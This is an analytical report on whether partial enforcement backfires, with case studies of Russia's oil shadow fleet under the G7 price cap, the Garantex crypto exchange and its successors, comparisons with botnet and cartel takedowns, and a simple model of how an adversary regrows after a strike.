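Russia began assembling a "shadow fleet" of tankers that use no Western services. In October 2026, 184 of the 285 tankers carrying Russian oil exports belonged to the shadow fleet, and 93 per cent of those 184 were more than 15 years old, according to KSE Institute's *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026).

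The ships also needed insurance. FleetLeaks' *EU Proposes Ban on Russia-Insured Oil Tankers* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the institute identified Russian cover for 52 of the 166 shadow tankers it was tracking. By October the count was 78 of 184.

Every ship needs a flag, a registration in a country that takes responsibility for it, and shadow tankers change theirs often. KSE Institute counted 41 tankers that had carried Russian oil under the flag of Equatorial Guinea since December 2025. Twenty of them had come from the registers of Cameroon or Sierra Leone, and 12 had already moved on, mainly to Russia's. Other tankers sail under false flags, claiming a registration they do not have. Wickenden (2026), in *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*, counted 40 of these at the end of October, down from 112 a year earlier. Over the same year, the share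 of the shadow fleet's oil carried under the Russian flag rose from 6 to 47 per cent. Navies have more freedom to board a ship without a valid flag, which may explain part of the change.

Some sellers kept using Western ships and falsified the price. A Western shipowner or insurer faces punishment only if an audit shows that it knowingly broke the rules, so a false document protects both sides. *Russian Oil Exports Under International Sanctions* (Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues, 2023) found that 96 per cent of the oil leaving the Pacific port of Kozmino in early 2023 sold for more than $60 a barrel, yet a substantial share of shipments still involved ships with Western owners or insurers.

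New traders replaced the Western companies that had handled the sales. In November 2026 the EU sanctioned 113 people and organisations, including companies in the United Arab Emirates, China, Seychelles and Oman that buy Russian oil products, according to FleetLeaks' *EU Sanctions Target Russian Energy Revenues* (2026). Some of the money now moves through cryptocurrency. KSE Institute could not identify a destination for 47 per cent of the shadow fleet's shipments in October.

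The fleet now carries about two thirds of Russia's seaborne oil. KSE Institute's *Russia Chartbook* (2026) puts its share at 67 per cent for October, with 78 per cent of crude and 33 per cent of refined products. Wickenden's figures for the same month add up to 63 per cent. The growth in the share is less certain. *Why the G7 Oil Price Cap Failed*, a study of 25,399 cargo records, estimates that the share averaged 40.5 per cent before the war and peaked at 62.6 per cent in 2024. The pre-war figure is hard to reconcile with the finding that more than 80 per cent of exports relied on Western services, so the study probably defines the fleet more broadly.

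Counts of the ships differ even more. The EU has listed over 690 vessels, according to FleetLeaks' *EU Sanctions Target Russian Refineries, Shadow Fleet* (2026). The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, puts the "dark fleet" at about 1,600 ships, according to Vivdych's *From “bad-guy fleet” to “good-guy fleet”* (2026). Sanctions lists grow over the years, and Wright's figure appears to include ships that serve other countries under sanctions. The 184 tankers in use in October are therefore a better guide to how many Russia needs in a month.

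### What Russia lost

Urals, Russia's main export crude, used to sell for almost as much as Brent, the international benchmark. *The Impact of the 2022 Oil Embargo and Price Cap* (Kilian, Rapson and Schipper, 2024) estimates that by March 2023 the sanctions had forced Russia to accept a discount of $32 a barrel relative to January 2022. It attributes about $15 of this to the cost of shipping oil to India instead of Europe, and the other $17 to the bargaining power of Indian buyers, who knew that Russia had few other customers.

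Both causes come from the embargo. Using Russian customs records, Babina, Hilgenstock and colleagues (2023) also found in *Assessing the Impact of International Sanctions on Russian Oil Exports* that exporters accepted large discounts in markets where the embargo had reduced demand. Kilian and colleagues conclude that the cap had a negligible effect on the price and that its main cost to Russia was the money spent on tankers. In early 2023 Urals sold for less than $60 a barrel, so enforcing the cap would have made no difference. When the price later rose above $60, the cap did not hold it down.

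US officials credited the cap with a larger effect, because Russia's revenue from oil and refined products was about 40 per cent lower in early 2023 than before the invasion. Kilian and colleagues reply that much of the fall came before the cap, and that revenue dropped only 15 per cent between November and December 2022. World prices were also falling. Russia's crude exports did not fall in volume in the year after the invasion, so governments at least kept the oil flowing, as they had intended.

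The discount has since shrunk and grown again. The gap between Russian export prices and the North Sea benchmark averaged $14 a barrel from 2023 to 2025, according to the International Energy Agency, and was $22.30 in October 2026, according to KSE Institute. The Moscow Times' *Russian Oil Discounts Hit 3-Year High as Middle East Supplies Recover* (2026) reports that sellers offered Urals at $31 to $33 below Brent in the first week of November, the widest discount since April 2023.

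Russia does not lose the whole discount at the port, though. Russian crude for delivery to India in December cost only $2.25 less than Brent. The rest of the port discount went mostly to the companies that shipped, insured and traded the oil, at a time when freight rates were very high. Some of that money went to Russian companies, since they manage the tankers that carry 26 per cent of the shadow fleet's oil. Russia could also recover money by inflating freight charges on oil that it sells under the cap, but Kilian and colleagues found no direct evidence of this.

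### Would a stricter measure have worked better?

Ukrainian officials and others wanted a much lower cap, close to what it costs Russia to extract the oil. Cardoso and colleagues tested this in a model in which Russia sells some oil at the cap, using Western services, and the rest at nearly the world price, using its own fleet. The fleet starts small, and Russia adds ships faster when the cap is lower because each new ship is worth more.

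In the paper's analysis, lowering the cap from $69 to $34 unexpectedly increased Russia's long-run profits slightly. The lower cap hurt Russia in the first quarter, before it could buy more ships, but it also reduced sales under the cap, which raised the world price of the oil the fleet carried.

Suppose Russia sells 4 million barrels a day through the fleet at a world price of $80, and another million at a $60 cap. It takes in $380 million a day. Western governments then lower the cap to $50, and Russia halves its capped sales, which now bring in $25 million. With less oil on the market, the world price rises to $90, and sales through the fleet bring in $360 million. Russia now earns $385 million a day, $5 million more than before, while producing less oil.

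In this example the world price has to rise by almost $9 before Russia comes out ahead, so the argument depends on how sharply prices respond to a small shortfall. It also depends on Russia cutting its capped sales. If most of its oil costs $5 to $15 a barrel to produce, Russia has little commercial reason to cut those sales at a cap of $50.

The model also covers the complete ban on Western services that the EU had first planned. A ban would have initially cut Russia's seaborne exports from about 5 million barrels a day to 2 million. But Russia would have built up its fleet so quickly that its profits would have been higher than under the cap after one quarter, and stayed higher until the end of the second year. In the long run, the ban and the cap each reduced profits by more than 23 per cent compared with no sanctions. The cap was about 2 per cent more effective and avoided the spike in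 world prices that a ban would have caused.

Cardoso and colleagues see this as an old problem with economic warfare. Planners target something the enemy relies on, and the enemy finds a substitute. In the Second World War, Allied bombers destroyed most of Germany's ball-bearing factories, but German munitions production continued.

Other models give different answers, mainly because they treat the fleet differently. Johnson, Rachel and Wolfram (2024), in *A Theory of Price Caps on Non-Renewable Resources*, argue that a binding cap can lead a producer to pump more, because it can no longer profit from holding oil back in the hope of a price spike. The extra oil then steadies the world price. They add that the cap works less well when it is leaky or weakly enforced. In related work, they held the size of the fleet fixed and found that lower caps reduce Russian profits. A fixed fleet is a reasonable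 assumption for the first few months of the cap, but less so for the years since.

One model, by Turner and Sappington (2024), predicts that a $60 cap would backfire by leaving Russia with higher profits than it would have made without sanctions. But the model also implies that Russia would ship more oil on tankers with Western services after the cap, and Russia actually shipped less.

### Sanctions on tankers and oil companies

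From 2025 the United States targeted the fleet itself more heavily. On 10 January it sanctioned 183 vessels, most of them shadow tankers, along with two large Russian oil producers. A bank, port or refinery that deals with a sanctioned tanker risks losing access to the American financial system, so sanctions can leave a ship without work.

There is some sign that this had an effect. In the cargo records in *Why the G7 Oil Price Cap Failed*, which run to January 2026, the shadow fleet's share peaked in 2024, so it must have fallen in 2025. But the study found no significant market reaction to any sanctions announcement after the outbreak of war. By October 2026, sanctioned tankers were carrying 60 per cent of Russia's seaborne oil, according to Wickenden. Sanctions evidently no longer keep most of these ships out of work.

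Removing tankers may hurt or help Russia, depending on the timing. Cardoso and colleagues simulated an unexpected loss of about 35 per cent of the fleet in the third year. If Russia was still shipping some oil on Western tankers, it shipped more on them at the capped price, and its profits fell. If it had stopped using Western tankers, less oil reached the market, the world price jumped, and Russia's long-run profits rose.

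Tankers with owners or insurers in the G7 and allied countries still carried 37 per cent of Russia's seaborne oil in October 2026, so sanctions on shadow tankers could reduce Russia's profits. But Urals crude cost about twice the EU's cap that month, which gave Russia a strong reason to falsify prices instead of complying.

In October 2025 the United States sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two biggest oil companies. A year later Rosneft was still the leading seller of the oil that shadow tankers carried. The United States had also eased its sanctions through OFAC's *General License No. 128D* (2026), which allows business with Lukoil's petrol stations outside Russia until April 2027. Britain says its sanctions now cover more than 90 per cent of Russia's oil production capacity, but Schuler (2026), in *UK Tightens Russian Oil Sanctions as U.S. Weighs Relief*, points out that this does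 not mean 90 per cent of production has stopped.

### The oil shock of 2026

The EU had by then replaced its fixed cap with one that followed the market, and in 2026 the cap stood at $44. When Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, world oil prices rose. The formula would have raised the cap too, but EU governments froze it on 23 July, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU locks in oil price cap in new Russia sanctions*. To get agreement, they let Greek shipping firms keep carrying Russian liquefied natural gas from the Arctic. Earlier in the year, the European Commission had also proposed a complete ban on maritime services, but that plan stalled, according to Euronews' *How the EU's maritime services ban ended in limbo* (2026).

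Urals crude reached $91 to $92 a barrel in October before falling to about $64 in November, according to Charter'97's *Prices For Russian Oil Have Plummeted* (2026). Wickenden reports that Russia earned €352 million a day from seaborne crude in October, the most in data going back to January 2022.

This does not show that the cap backfired, since the closure of the strait raised prices for every exporter. Russia's budget revenue from oil and gas was actually 17 per cent lower in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier. The Insider's *Russia’s oil and gas revenues fall 17% in 2026* (2026) attributes the fall to Ukrainian attacks on oil infrastructure and a stronger rouble. In November, however, revenue was nearly 45 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Russia's Oil and Gas Revenue Jumps 45% in November* (2026). The war, the exchange rate and events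 in the Middle East all affect these figures, so they are very weak evidence of what the cap did.

Wickenden estimates that a fully enforced cap of $30, with lower caps on refined products, would have cut Russia's seaborne oil revenue in October by a quarter. The estimate is useful for showing how much money is at stake, but it is a poor forecast because such a cap would have given Russia even more reason to use its own fleet.

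Meanwhile, the policies of the governments imposing sanctions have diverged. Shipping rates reached record levels in the autumn, and Wright said in October that the United States would let investors buy sanctioned tankers and return them to legal trade. The EU, by contrast, is targeting more of the businesses that keep the fleet running. *EU Targets Shadow Fleet Shipowners, Managers and Insurers in New Russia Sanctions* (Schuler, 2026) describes the November measures, and the Commission has since proposed banning tankers with Russian insurance. The ban may not change much at first, since an S&P Global analysis cited by FleetLeaks found no oil tankers with Russian insurance among the ships that unloaded in the Netherlands in November.

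### Did the cap backfire?

The cap probably left Russia with less oil income than it would have had otherwise. Russia had to pay for the tankers, and nothing suggests that it would have bought so many old ones if Western ships could still have carried its oil at any price. The embargo cost it much more. At October's export volume of 6.8 million barrels a day, a discount of $22.30 a barrel comes to about $4.7 billion a month, although some of that came back to Russian shipping companies.

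The cap did, however, strengthen Russia's ability to withstand further sanctions. A complete ban on Western services would have affected more than 80 per cent of its seaborne exports in 2022, but could affect at most 37 per cent today. The fleet is the clearest example so far of parallel infrastructure, and it fits the exception to Windle and Farrell's argument that criminals under pressure end up with worse methods. Russia's new method was worse than the old one, but most of its cost came at the start, and Russia can keep using the ships it now has.

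The cap's partial nature is less clearly to blame. Cardoso and colleagues estimate that a complete ban would have made Russia build the fleet faster. Western governments could have preserved their leverage only by not using it. That would have been worthwhile if they had expected three months of severely reduced exports to matter more later.

The fleet's old tankers are also more likely to spill oil, and because their insurance is doubtful, coastal countries are more likely to have to pay for the damage. Peter Andreas argued in 2005 that sanctions can create ties among political leaders, organised criminals and smugglers, both in the target country and in its neighbours, and that these ties can outlast the sanctions. His main case was the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s. According to a summary in The Dish's *The Problem With Sanctions* (2009), evading the sanctions there encouraged both business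 people and officials to disregard the law.

Nobody can test this on Russia yet, because the sanctions are still in force. The move from false flags to the Russian flag suggests the fleet is becoming an openly state-backed business, unlike the smuggling gangs Andreas had in mind. The tankers may not stay in the fleet long, since most are already old and some may return to legal trade under the American plan. But the people who learned to disguise a ship's owner or the price of its cargo can sell the same service to the next country under sanctions.

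## The Garantex exchange and its successors

Garantex, a Russian cryptocurrency exchange, was a difficult target when the United States sanctioned it in 2022 and tried to close it in 2025, because holders of cryptocurrency can move it to a new address in minutes, often without anyone's permission. Russia's tanker fleet, by contrast, took years and a great deal of money to assemble.

Garantex let customers swap digital currencies for each other or for ordinary money. According to *Garantex, Grinex, and the A7A5 Token*, by the cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs, the exchange was originally registered in Estonia and moved its operations to a Moscow skyscraper in 2019. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Garantex Cryptocurrency Exchange Disrupted in International Operation* puts its transactions since April 2019 at $96 billion or more. Its users included the ransomware groups LockBit and Conti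 and traders on Hydra, then the largest dark-web market.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2025) alleges that Garantex's managers knew criminals were using the exchange. Between 2019 and April 2022, an outside company gave about 15,000 incoming deposits its highest risk score, and Garantex accepted 98 per cent of them. Some customers had registered under names such as "hacker" and "Cashout". But the Justice Department counts only hundreds of millions of dollars in criminal proceeds, at most about 1 per cent of Garantex's total volume. Changes in that volume are therefore only a rough guide to how much criminal money the exchange handled.

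### Nearly three years under sanctions

On 5 April 2022 the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) put Garantex on its sanctions list, which bars Americans from doing business with the exchange. The listing did not shut down the exchange's servers or websites. The next day Garantex's main technical administrator, Aleksej Besciokov, told a server company that he could no longer use American providers, but prosecutors say he kept renting from one.

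Other exchanges check payments against lists of sanctioned businesses' known addresses. Much of Garantex's money was in USDT, a token that Tether issues and pegs to the US dollar. From early 2023, Garantex moved its working stock of USDT to new addresses every day, so the lists were always out of date. In December 2023, one of its administrators wrote on Telegram that adding addresses to the US list was a "slow bureaucratic process" that lagged far behind Garantex. In just over two years after the listing, a single American exchange handled more than 5,470 transactions with Garantex, worth over $83 million.

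Garantex seems to have grown under sanctions. Cryptonewz (2025) cites an estimate by Elliptic, another tracing company, that it handled more than $60 billion after the listing. If the Justice Department's total of $96 billion is right, Garantex handled about $36 billion in the three years before the listing, and its monthly average rose from about $1 billion to $1.7 billion. The growth may not have lasted. In *Same Garantex, Different Sauce. “New” Russian Exchange Grinex Launched*, Syrotin (2025), who investigates crypto crime at the tracing company Global Ledger, counted $14.5 billion for 2024, or $1.2 billion a month. That count covers only three currencies, so it probably misses some of the business.

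Garantex's growth after the listing is poor evidence that the listing backfired. Russia had invaded Ukraine six weeks before the listing, and Russian companies soon found it hard to pay foreign suppliers in dollars or euros through banks. *The Shadow Crypto Economy Feeding Russia's War Machine* describes tokens such as USDT as indispensable for these payments. Demand for an exchange like Garantex would have risen even without the listing, perhaps by more.

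The listing was also weak because the EU did not match it for almost three years. Britain imposed restrictions in 2022, but the EU waited until February 2025, according to *Countering the use of crypto-assets to circumvent sanctions against Russia*, an analysis from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM. By Syrotin's count, $6.5 billion of Garantex's transactions in 2024, or 45 per cent of its volume, were with companies that held EU licences.

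Investigators used the time before the seizure to obtain copies of Garantex's servers, including its customer and accounting databases. Elliptic (2025) developed new methods for recognising Garantex's addresses even though they changed daily. A quick seizure in 2022 might have produced neither the copies nor the methods. But by the end of 2024, a replacement for Garantex also existed.

### The freeze and the seizure

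US prosecutors filed their indictment under seal on 27 February 2025. On 5 March, Garantex told customers that it was suspending all services because Tether had blocked wallets holding more than 2.5 billion roubles, or about $28 million, according to Axios' *U.S. seizes Russian crypto exchange popular with cybercriminals* (2025). The next day the US Secret Service seized three of Garantex's domain names, while German and Finnish police seized servers. The Justice Department put the frozen funds at over $26 million.

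The law firm Willkie (2025) notes that Indian police reportedly arrested Besciokov soon afterwards. He died in a Delhi jail on 31 August, of a heart attack according to the lawyer who spoke to the investigative journalism network ICIJ (2025). No court has tested the charges against him.

Tether could freeze the money because it issues USDT and can block any address from spending it. Bitcoin and ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, have no issuer with that power. Anyone with the private key, a secret code that authorises payments, can move these coins even after the police have seized the exchange's website and servers.

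Garantex began consolidating its remaining funds at once. On 6 March, one of its inactive wallets received 3,256 ether, and others collected bitcoin from addresses that had been idle for years. Syrotin (2025), in *Beyond the Freeze*, found more than $15 million that the freeze had not reached. Global Ledger's *Garantex Payout Scheme Revealed. At Least $25M Paid Out, More to Follow* later traced over $34 million that Garantex had gathered to repay customers.

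The freeze caught between about two fifths and two thirds of the cryptocurrency that investigators could find, excluding a new rouble token that Garantex also held. The true share was lower if Garantex had reserves that nobody has traced. The $26 million frozen was also small for a business of this size. Garantex handled that much in about 16 hours at its 2024 rate.

### Grinex and the rouble token

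Within days, Telegram channels linked to Garantex were advertising Grinex, an exchange registered in Kyrgyzstan, as a "new platform with familiar functionality". Its website looked much like Garantex's. One of Grinex's managers told Global Ledger that customers were visiting Garantex's office and moving their funds to Grinex.

The transfer relied on A7A5, a digital token worth one rouble. Old Vector, a Kyrgyz company, issues it for A7, a Russian cross-border payments business. Ilan Shor, a Moldovan oligarch, and Promsvyazbank, a Russian bank, own A7, and both are under sanctions. Tether has no control over A7A5, and a Western government can't expect Old Vector to freeze any tokens.

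Syrotin traced A7A5 tokens from Garantex to Grinex. Garantex had been collecting them in one wallet since 8 February, and after Tether's freeze it sent them through a chain of single-use addresses. On 10 March somebody destroyed about 5 billion of the tokens, 96 per cent of all A7A5, and created the same number ten minutes later. Syrotin thinks this was meant to make the money look clean. The new tokens went to Grinex, which credited Garantex's customers with A7A5 equal to their frozen balances. The customers could trade or redeem these tokens.

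At that week's exchange rate, 5 billion roubles came to about $56 million, twice what Tether had frozen. The tokens were worth that much only if someone would exchange them for other money.

### What the operators had prepared

Kyrgyz government records show that Grinex was incorporated in December 2024, three months before the seizure. The website of Meer, a third exchange with the same trading interface, was registered on 9 December. Garantex executives had met Shor's representatives before the seizure to arrange for A7A5 to trade on their exchange. The Bitcoin wallet that Garantex later used to repay customers received its first deposit on 28 January 2025.

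TRM dates Garantex's first moves into A7A5 to January rather than February, and sees them as a sign that the operators knew a crackdown was coming. That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. A7A5 was new at the time, and an exchange that had agreed to list it would need a stock of it. Garantex was also under US sanctions, so its operators had reason to prepare a replacement even without warning of a particular raid.

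If the operators expected a raid, they probably did not know the date. They left more than $26 million in USDT where Tether could freeze it, and Besciokov was soon in a country where the police could arrest him. The evidence supports a general contingency plan better than a leak.

The preparations may have begun much earlier. TRM Labs considers TokenSpot, another Kyrgyz exchange, a likely front for Garantex. TokenSpot handled over $4 billion from December 2023 to March 2026 and sent $88 million to Garantex and Grinex. TRM bases its judgment on transaction patterns, which are less certain evidence than a company record.

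### How far the business recovered

By 20 March, Grinex had handled only about $42 million in USDT, a pace roughly a twentieth of Garantex's in 2024. Syrotin (2025), in *OFAC-Sanctioned Grinex Processed~7.3B USDT Since March*, puts the total by 14 August at about $7.3 billion, or $45 million a day, compared with Garantex's average of $40 million a day in 2024. The two counts cover different currencies, but they suggest that Grinex had replaced most or all of the lost volume within about five months.

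It is harder to establish which customers left for good. Syrotin found 180 exchanges that had dealt with Grinex directly or through intermediaries, so the seizure had not cut Grinex off from the wider market. Garantex's customers lost access to their money, many for a long time. Garantex did not announce repayments in bitcoin and ether until 30 July, and Global Ledger later estimated that about $25 million had reached customers. The delay of nearly five months may have driven some customers elsewhere, but the repayments gave the others a reason to stay.

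The volumes reported for A7A5 are much larger and vary with what the analysts count. Chainalysis, a fourth tracing company, counted $79 billion by November 2025, according to *The Fugitive Oligarch, The Cryptocurrency, And A 'Wild' Kremlin-Blessed Sanctions Evasion Scheme*. Fortune (2026) gives a later figure of about $93 billion. TRM estimated $72 billion for 2025, according to Yellow's *Illicit Crypto Hits Record $158B As Russia's A7A5 Stablecoin Dominates Sanctions Flows*. Bloomberg Law's *Russia-Linked Stablecoin’s Transactions Top $100 Billion in Year* (2026) reports that the token had passed $100 billion in transactions by 22 January 2026, but that Elliptic put actual trading at only $17.3 billion.

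The gap arises because transfer totals include money that never changes owner. If a company passes a million dollars through five of its own addresses, the total rises by about five million dollars, although nobody has bought anything. Trading figures can also be misleading. Syrotin found one wallet that had made more than 5,000 trades between A7A5 and USDT, apparently to make A7A5 look popular.

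Because of these problems, a recent rise in illicit cryptocurrency flows may not be evidence of a large backfire. TRM reports that these flows rose from $64.5 billion in 2024 to $158 billion in 2025, mainly because of Russia. It attributes $72 billion to A7A5 and $39 billion to A7's wallets. Much of this money was probably payment for trade that Russian companies used to settle through banks, and it counts as illicit because the businesses handling it are under sanctions.

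A7A5 was already in use before March 2025, so the seizure of Garantex did not create it either. A7 built it to get payments past sanctions on Russian banks. The seizure did give the token an early boost. By Syrotin's count, a single Grinex wallet once held 88 per cent of the supply. A7A5 is parallel infrastructure, like the tanker fleet, and it arose mostly because of the wider sanctions.

### Was Grinex easier to attack?

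On 14 August 2025 OFAC sanctioned Grinex, Old Vector, A7 and two of A7's subsidiaries, and listed Garantex again. Digital Policy Alert's *Department of the Treasury imposed sanctions on Garantex, Grinex, Executives* records that the action also covered Garantex's executives. Foreign banks that keep dealing with the network now risk sanctions themselves. Grinex had operated for five months before it was listed, compared with about three years for Garantex. It was easier to identify because American officials already had Garantex's customer records and tracing companies were watching when the money moved.

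Grinex's funds were harder to freeze than Garantex's. In August, Global Ledger found that Grinex's wallets held about $6.9 million in USDT and 1.3 billion A7A5 tokens worth roughly $15 million. Tether, which issues USDT, could therefore have blocked only about a third of the value. OFAC's list of addresses was also incomplete. Global Ledger knew of 312 Grinex wallets, and four that OFAC had not listed were still active with significant balances.

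But Grinex still depended partly on Tether. A Russian importer who holds A7A5 still has to pay a supplier in China or Turkey, who will probably want dollars or a close substitute. The network therefore needs a steady supply of USDT, and each purchase gives Tether and the tracing companies another chance to find the network. Global Ledger's chief executive, Lex Fisun, thinks sanctions on A7A5's backers probably limit how much USDT they can obtain.

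Some signs suggest that the pressure had some effect. By January 2026, A7A5's daily transactions had fallen from a peak of over $1.5 billion to around $500 million, and Elliptic saw indications that demand had stalled. The timing fits the August sanctions, but a drop in artificial trading would produce the same fall.

In April 2026, 13 months after it replaced Garantex, Grinex suspended operations following a theft of about $13.7 million. According to The Insider, Grinex blamed Western intelligence services and complained that sanctions and blocked wallets had put it under "systemic pressure" since its launch. TRM thinks an outside attack is more likely than a fraud by the owners. Chainalysis, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), says insiders may have staged the theft. Whoever took the USDT quickly swapped it for tokens that no issuer could freeze.

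It is unclear whether Grinex ever reopened. A7 survived, and by September 2026 it had an extensive network of shell companies that buy goods for Russia's defence industry, according to Militarnyi's *AI, Cryptocurrency, and Shell Companies* (2026). Closing another exchange would inconvenience A7 but leave the company, its bank and its token in place.

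## What the cases share and where they differ

Most of the adversaries recovered, a few suffered lasting damage, and in Mexico the number of murders rose. The table covers only the December 2022 seizures for booters and only the March 2025 action for Garantex.

| Case | What the action removed or blocked | Time to recovery | What the adversary changed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine interdiction | At most a quarter of the estimated flow | Under a year after the boat strikes began | Routes, landing places, size of loads and boats | Displacement and recovery; the boat strikes appear to have backfired in harm |
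| Mexican cartel leaders | 20 of the 37 most wanted by January 2011 | No clear fall in trafficking to recover from | New leaders, splits, rivals taking territory | Backfire in harm; no clear change in trafficking |
| Conficker | The author's access to 5 to 13 million machines | Never | More domain names, direct links between machines | Lasting damage |
| GameOver Zeus | Control of nearly all active machines | First attempt after five weeks; never regained its size | A simpler design with central servers | Lasting damage; bank theft probably moved to others |
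| TrickBot | 94% of the servers Microsoft had found | Days to weeks | New servers, newer malware | Recovery |
| Emotet | Several hundred servers, then the malware itself | Nearly ten months, and incomplete | New encryption, a faster route to ransomware | Damage, then partial recovery |
| Booters | 48 sites, about half of those operating | About six weeks | New domains, fewer of them in the United States | Recovery, partly through new operators |
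| Russian oil | Western services for oil sold above the cap | By 2026 its own fleet carried about two thirds of seaborne exports | Ships, flags, insurers and traders | Some lost income; more resistant to later sanctions |
| Garantex | Domains, servers and about $26 million | About five months | A new exchange and a rouble token | Recovery, with funds that are harder to freeze |

None of these cases provides good evidence that partial action increased the adversary's capacity. Russia comes closest, but only in its ability to withstand another round of sanctions. There is better evidence that partial action increased harm, as with the murders that followed the removal of Mexican cartel leaders. Even critics of drug enforcement tend to describe displacement rather than growth. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, writes that enforcement mainly shifts the market "without much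 impact on its overall size".

However, few cases have data good enough to reveal a backfire in capacity. The Mexican studies and the counts of denial-of-service attacks allow a reasonable guess at what would have happened without the intervention. The TrickBot and Garantex cases offer little basis for comparison, so a moderate backfire or a moderate success could have gone unnoticed.

In the botnets that suffered lasting damage, the operators had lost control of the infected machines, which take a long time to replace. TrickBot's operators mostly lost servers, which they could rent again within days.

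### How well the cases support each mechanism

The evidence is strongest for parallel infrastructure. Russia now has a tanker fleet that it is very unlikely to have assembled otherwise. The network around Garantex has a token that Western companies cannot freeze, although the wider sanctions on Russian banks explain the token better than the action against Garantex does. In both cases, a state or a large business could pay the initial cost. Booter operators built nothing comparable and bought another domain name instead.

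Adversaries learned in almost every case, but learning mostly helped them survive and rarely helped them grow. Garantex changed its addresses daily, booter operators got their replacement sites running faster, and Conficker's author wrote a tougher version that infected far fewer machines. Ife and colleagues cite Dittrich, who reviewed botnet takedowns between 2009 and 2011 and concluded that operators would keep making their systems more resilient and that takedowns would become harder and more expensive. This may be true of the most capable operators, but defenders learn too, as the clean-up of machines infected with Emotet showed.

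Whether the survivors earn more depends on who is left. The Jalisco cartel benefited when its rivals were removed, and the largest surviving booter benefited from the 2018 seizures, but the 2022 seizures had no such effect. Where survivors did gain, much of what they gained was business that others had lost. The estimate for Colombian cocaine is the main evidence that enforcement can increase the revenue of a whole trade.

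The evidence for dispersal is mixed. More armed groups appeared in Mexican cartels' territory after the cartels lost their leaders, though some had no known link to a cartel. Magliocca and colleagues argue that interdiction also breaks up integrated trafficking organisations, because leaving more decisions to local groups reduces risk. But the program that delivered Dyre moved to more centralised servers after police intervened, and the Jalisco cartel held together after its leader's death.

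It is plausible that the hardest members survive, but this is difficult to observe without knowing how capable each member was beforehand. Ife and colleagues mention Clayton's study of email at a British internet provider after the hosting company McColo went offline in 2008. Spam fell sharply, but some of the provider's ways of detecting it also became less effective, as one would expect if the filters had been best at catching the spam that disappeared. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may drive out only people who were weakly committed to the business.

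In *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact*, Manzi and Calderoni (2026) simulated five years of a drug trafficking group's activity, using details from a large police investigation in Naples. They compared groups organised for efficiency with groups organised for secrecy. An efficient group shares information freely and handles more business, but it is easier to detect. Efficient groups did better when arrests were light, and secretive groups were more likely to survive when arrests were heavy. Heavy enforcement could therefore leave behind the groups that are hardest to find. Secrecy also limits how much these groups can sell, so the remaining trade might be smaller, though harder to police.

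Whether defenders lose their sources of information depends mostly on how they plan the operation. The boat strikes made allies reluctant to share intelligence, and one Microsoft takedown seized domain names that other defenders were using to monitor infections. But investigators copied Garantex's customer database before closing the exchange, and Dutch police learned about AlphaBay's customers by secretly running the market many of them moved to.

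### Which cases people remember

An adversary that returns after a takedown makes the news again, so it gets more attention than one that disappears. Police seized 48 booters in December 2022, and the 23 that never came back will probably get little further coverage.

Suppose police carry out 100 takedowns. Seventy targets never return, 28 recover, and two come back stronger than they would otherwise have been. The backfire rate is 2 per cent. If people remember only the 30 targets that returned, the rate appears to be about 7 per cent, and the other 28 takedowns look like failures even if each put its target out of action for months.

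The word "entrenched" adds to the problem, since an adversary that collapses when first attacked is unlikely to be called entrenched afterwards. A target that vanishes also leaves researchers much less to measure. To show that takedowns often fail to solve the problem for good, Vu and colleagues cite targets that survived or came back: Conficker, which left infections behind; LockBit, which returned within a week; and an online harassment forum that recovered within a few months after technology companies tried to shut it down in 2022.

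A fairer test would include every operation, including the forgotten ones. Ife and colleagues mention one attempt, a survey by Shirazi that classified 19 botnet takedowns from 2008 to 2014. Another, the spam analysis by Edwards and colleagues, found that most takedowns had little effect after six weeks, so forgotten successes can't explain all of the pessimism about takedowns. But in an analysis of total spam, a takedown that finished off one botnet would look like a failure if another botnet took over its customers.

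Other biases make partial action look better than it is. Police announce arrests and seizures on the day they happen, when the effect is greatest. They also tend to go after an adversary when it is unusually active, so its activity might have fallen anyway. If a rival grows because of the operation, few people will make the connection.

### A simple model of regrowth

The following model is an illustration and does not describe any particular adversary. Suppose an adversary's capacity grows at a constant rate r, so that after t days it is e^(rt) times its starting size. A strike removes a share f of it, leaving 1 − f. If the survivors grow at the same rate as before, the adversary is back at its old size after

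ln(1/(1 − f)) / r days.

If capacity doubles every 30 days, r is about 0.023 a day. A strike that removes half of it sets the adversary back 30 days, the time capacity takes to double once. A strike that removes 94 per cent sets the adversary back about 122 days, because capacity has to double just over four times. Each further halving of what is left adds another 30 days, so removing 97 per cent instead of 94 adds as much delay as removing the first half.

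Removal alone therefore only delays the adversary, but the adversary never makes up the lost time. An adversary that loses half its capacity stays at half the size it would otherwise have been and reaches every later milestone 30 days late. Someone who compares it only with its size before the strike will see a full recovery after a month and conclude that the strike achieved nothing.

To backfire, the strike has to cause some lasting change in the adversary. Suppose it makes the survivors grow at a faster rate, r′. They overtake the path they would have been on without the strike after

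ln(1/(1 − f)) / (r′ − r) days.

| If growth after the strike is 20% faster | Strike removes 50% | Strike removes 94% |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary regains its old size | Day 25 | Day 101 |
| Adversary overtakes the no-action path | Day 150 | Day 609 |

The larger strike takes about four times as long to backfire, even though it has provoked exactly the same change in the adversary.

Total harm takes longer to catch up than capacity does. If daily harm is proportional to capacity, the 50 per cent strike prevents a good deal of harm in the first 150 days, and the adversary doesn't cancel that out until about day 188. Whether the strike was a mistake then depends on whether the defenders can do anything useful in those six months.

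### What the model leaves out

In this model, an adversary left alone keeps doubling, and by day 609 it would be more than a million times its original size. Real adversaries run out of vulnerable computers, customers or recruits long before they reach that size.

Suppose growth slows as the adversary approaches a ceiling, following the standard S-shaped curve for populations. If an adversary at half its ceiling loses half its capacity and then grows 20 per cent faster than it would have, it overtakes the no-action path on about day 238, compared with day 150 without a ceiling. By day 238 both paths have passed 99 per cent of the ceiling, so the backfire is too small to matter. In a mature market, a serious backfire in capacity therefore requires a higher ceiling. The Jalisco cartel's ceiling may have risen when the government removed its rivals, because the cartel could expand into their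 territory.

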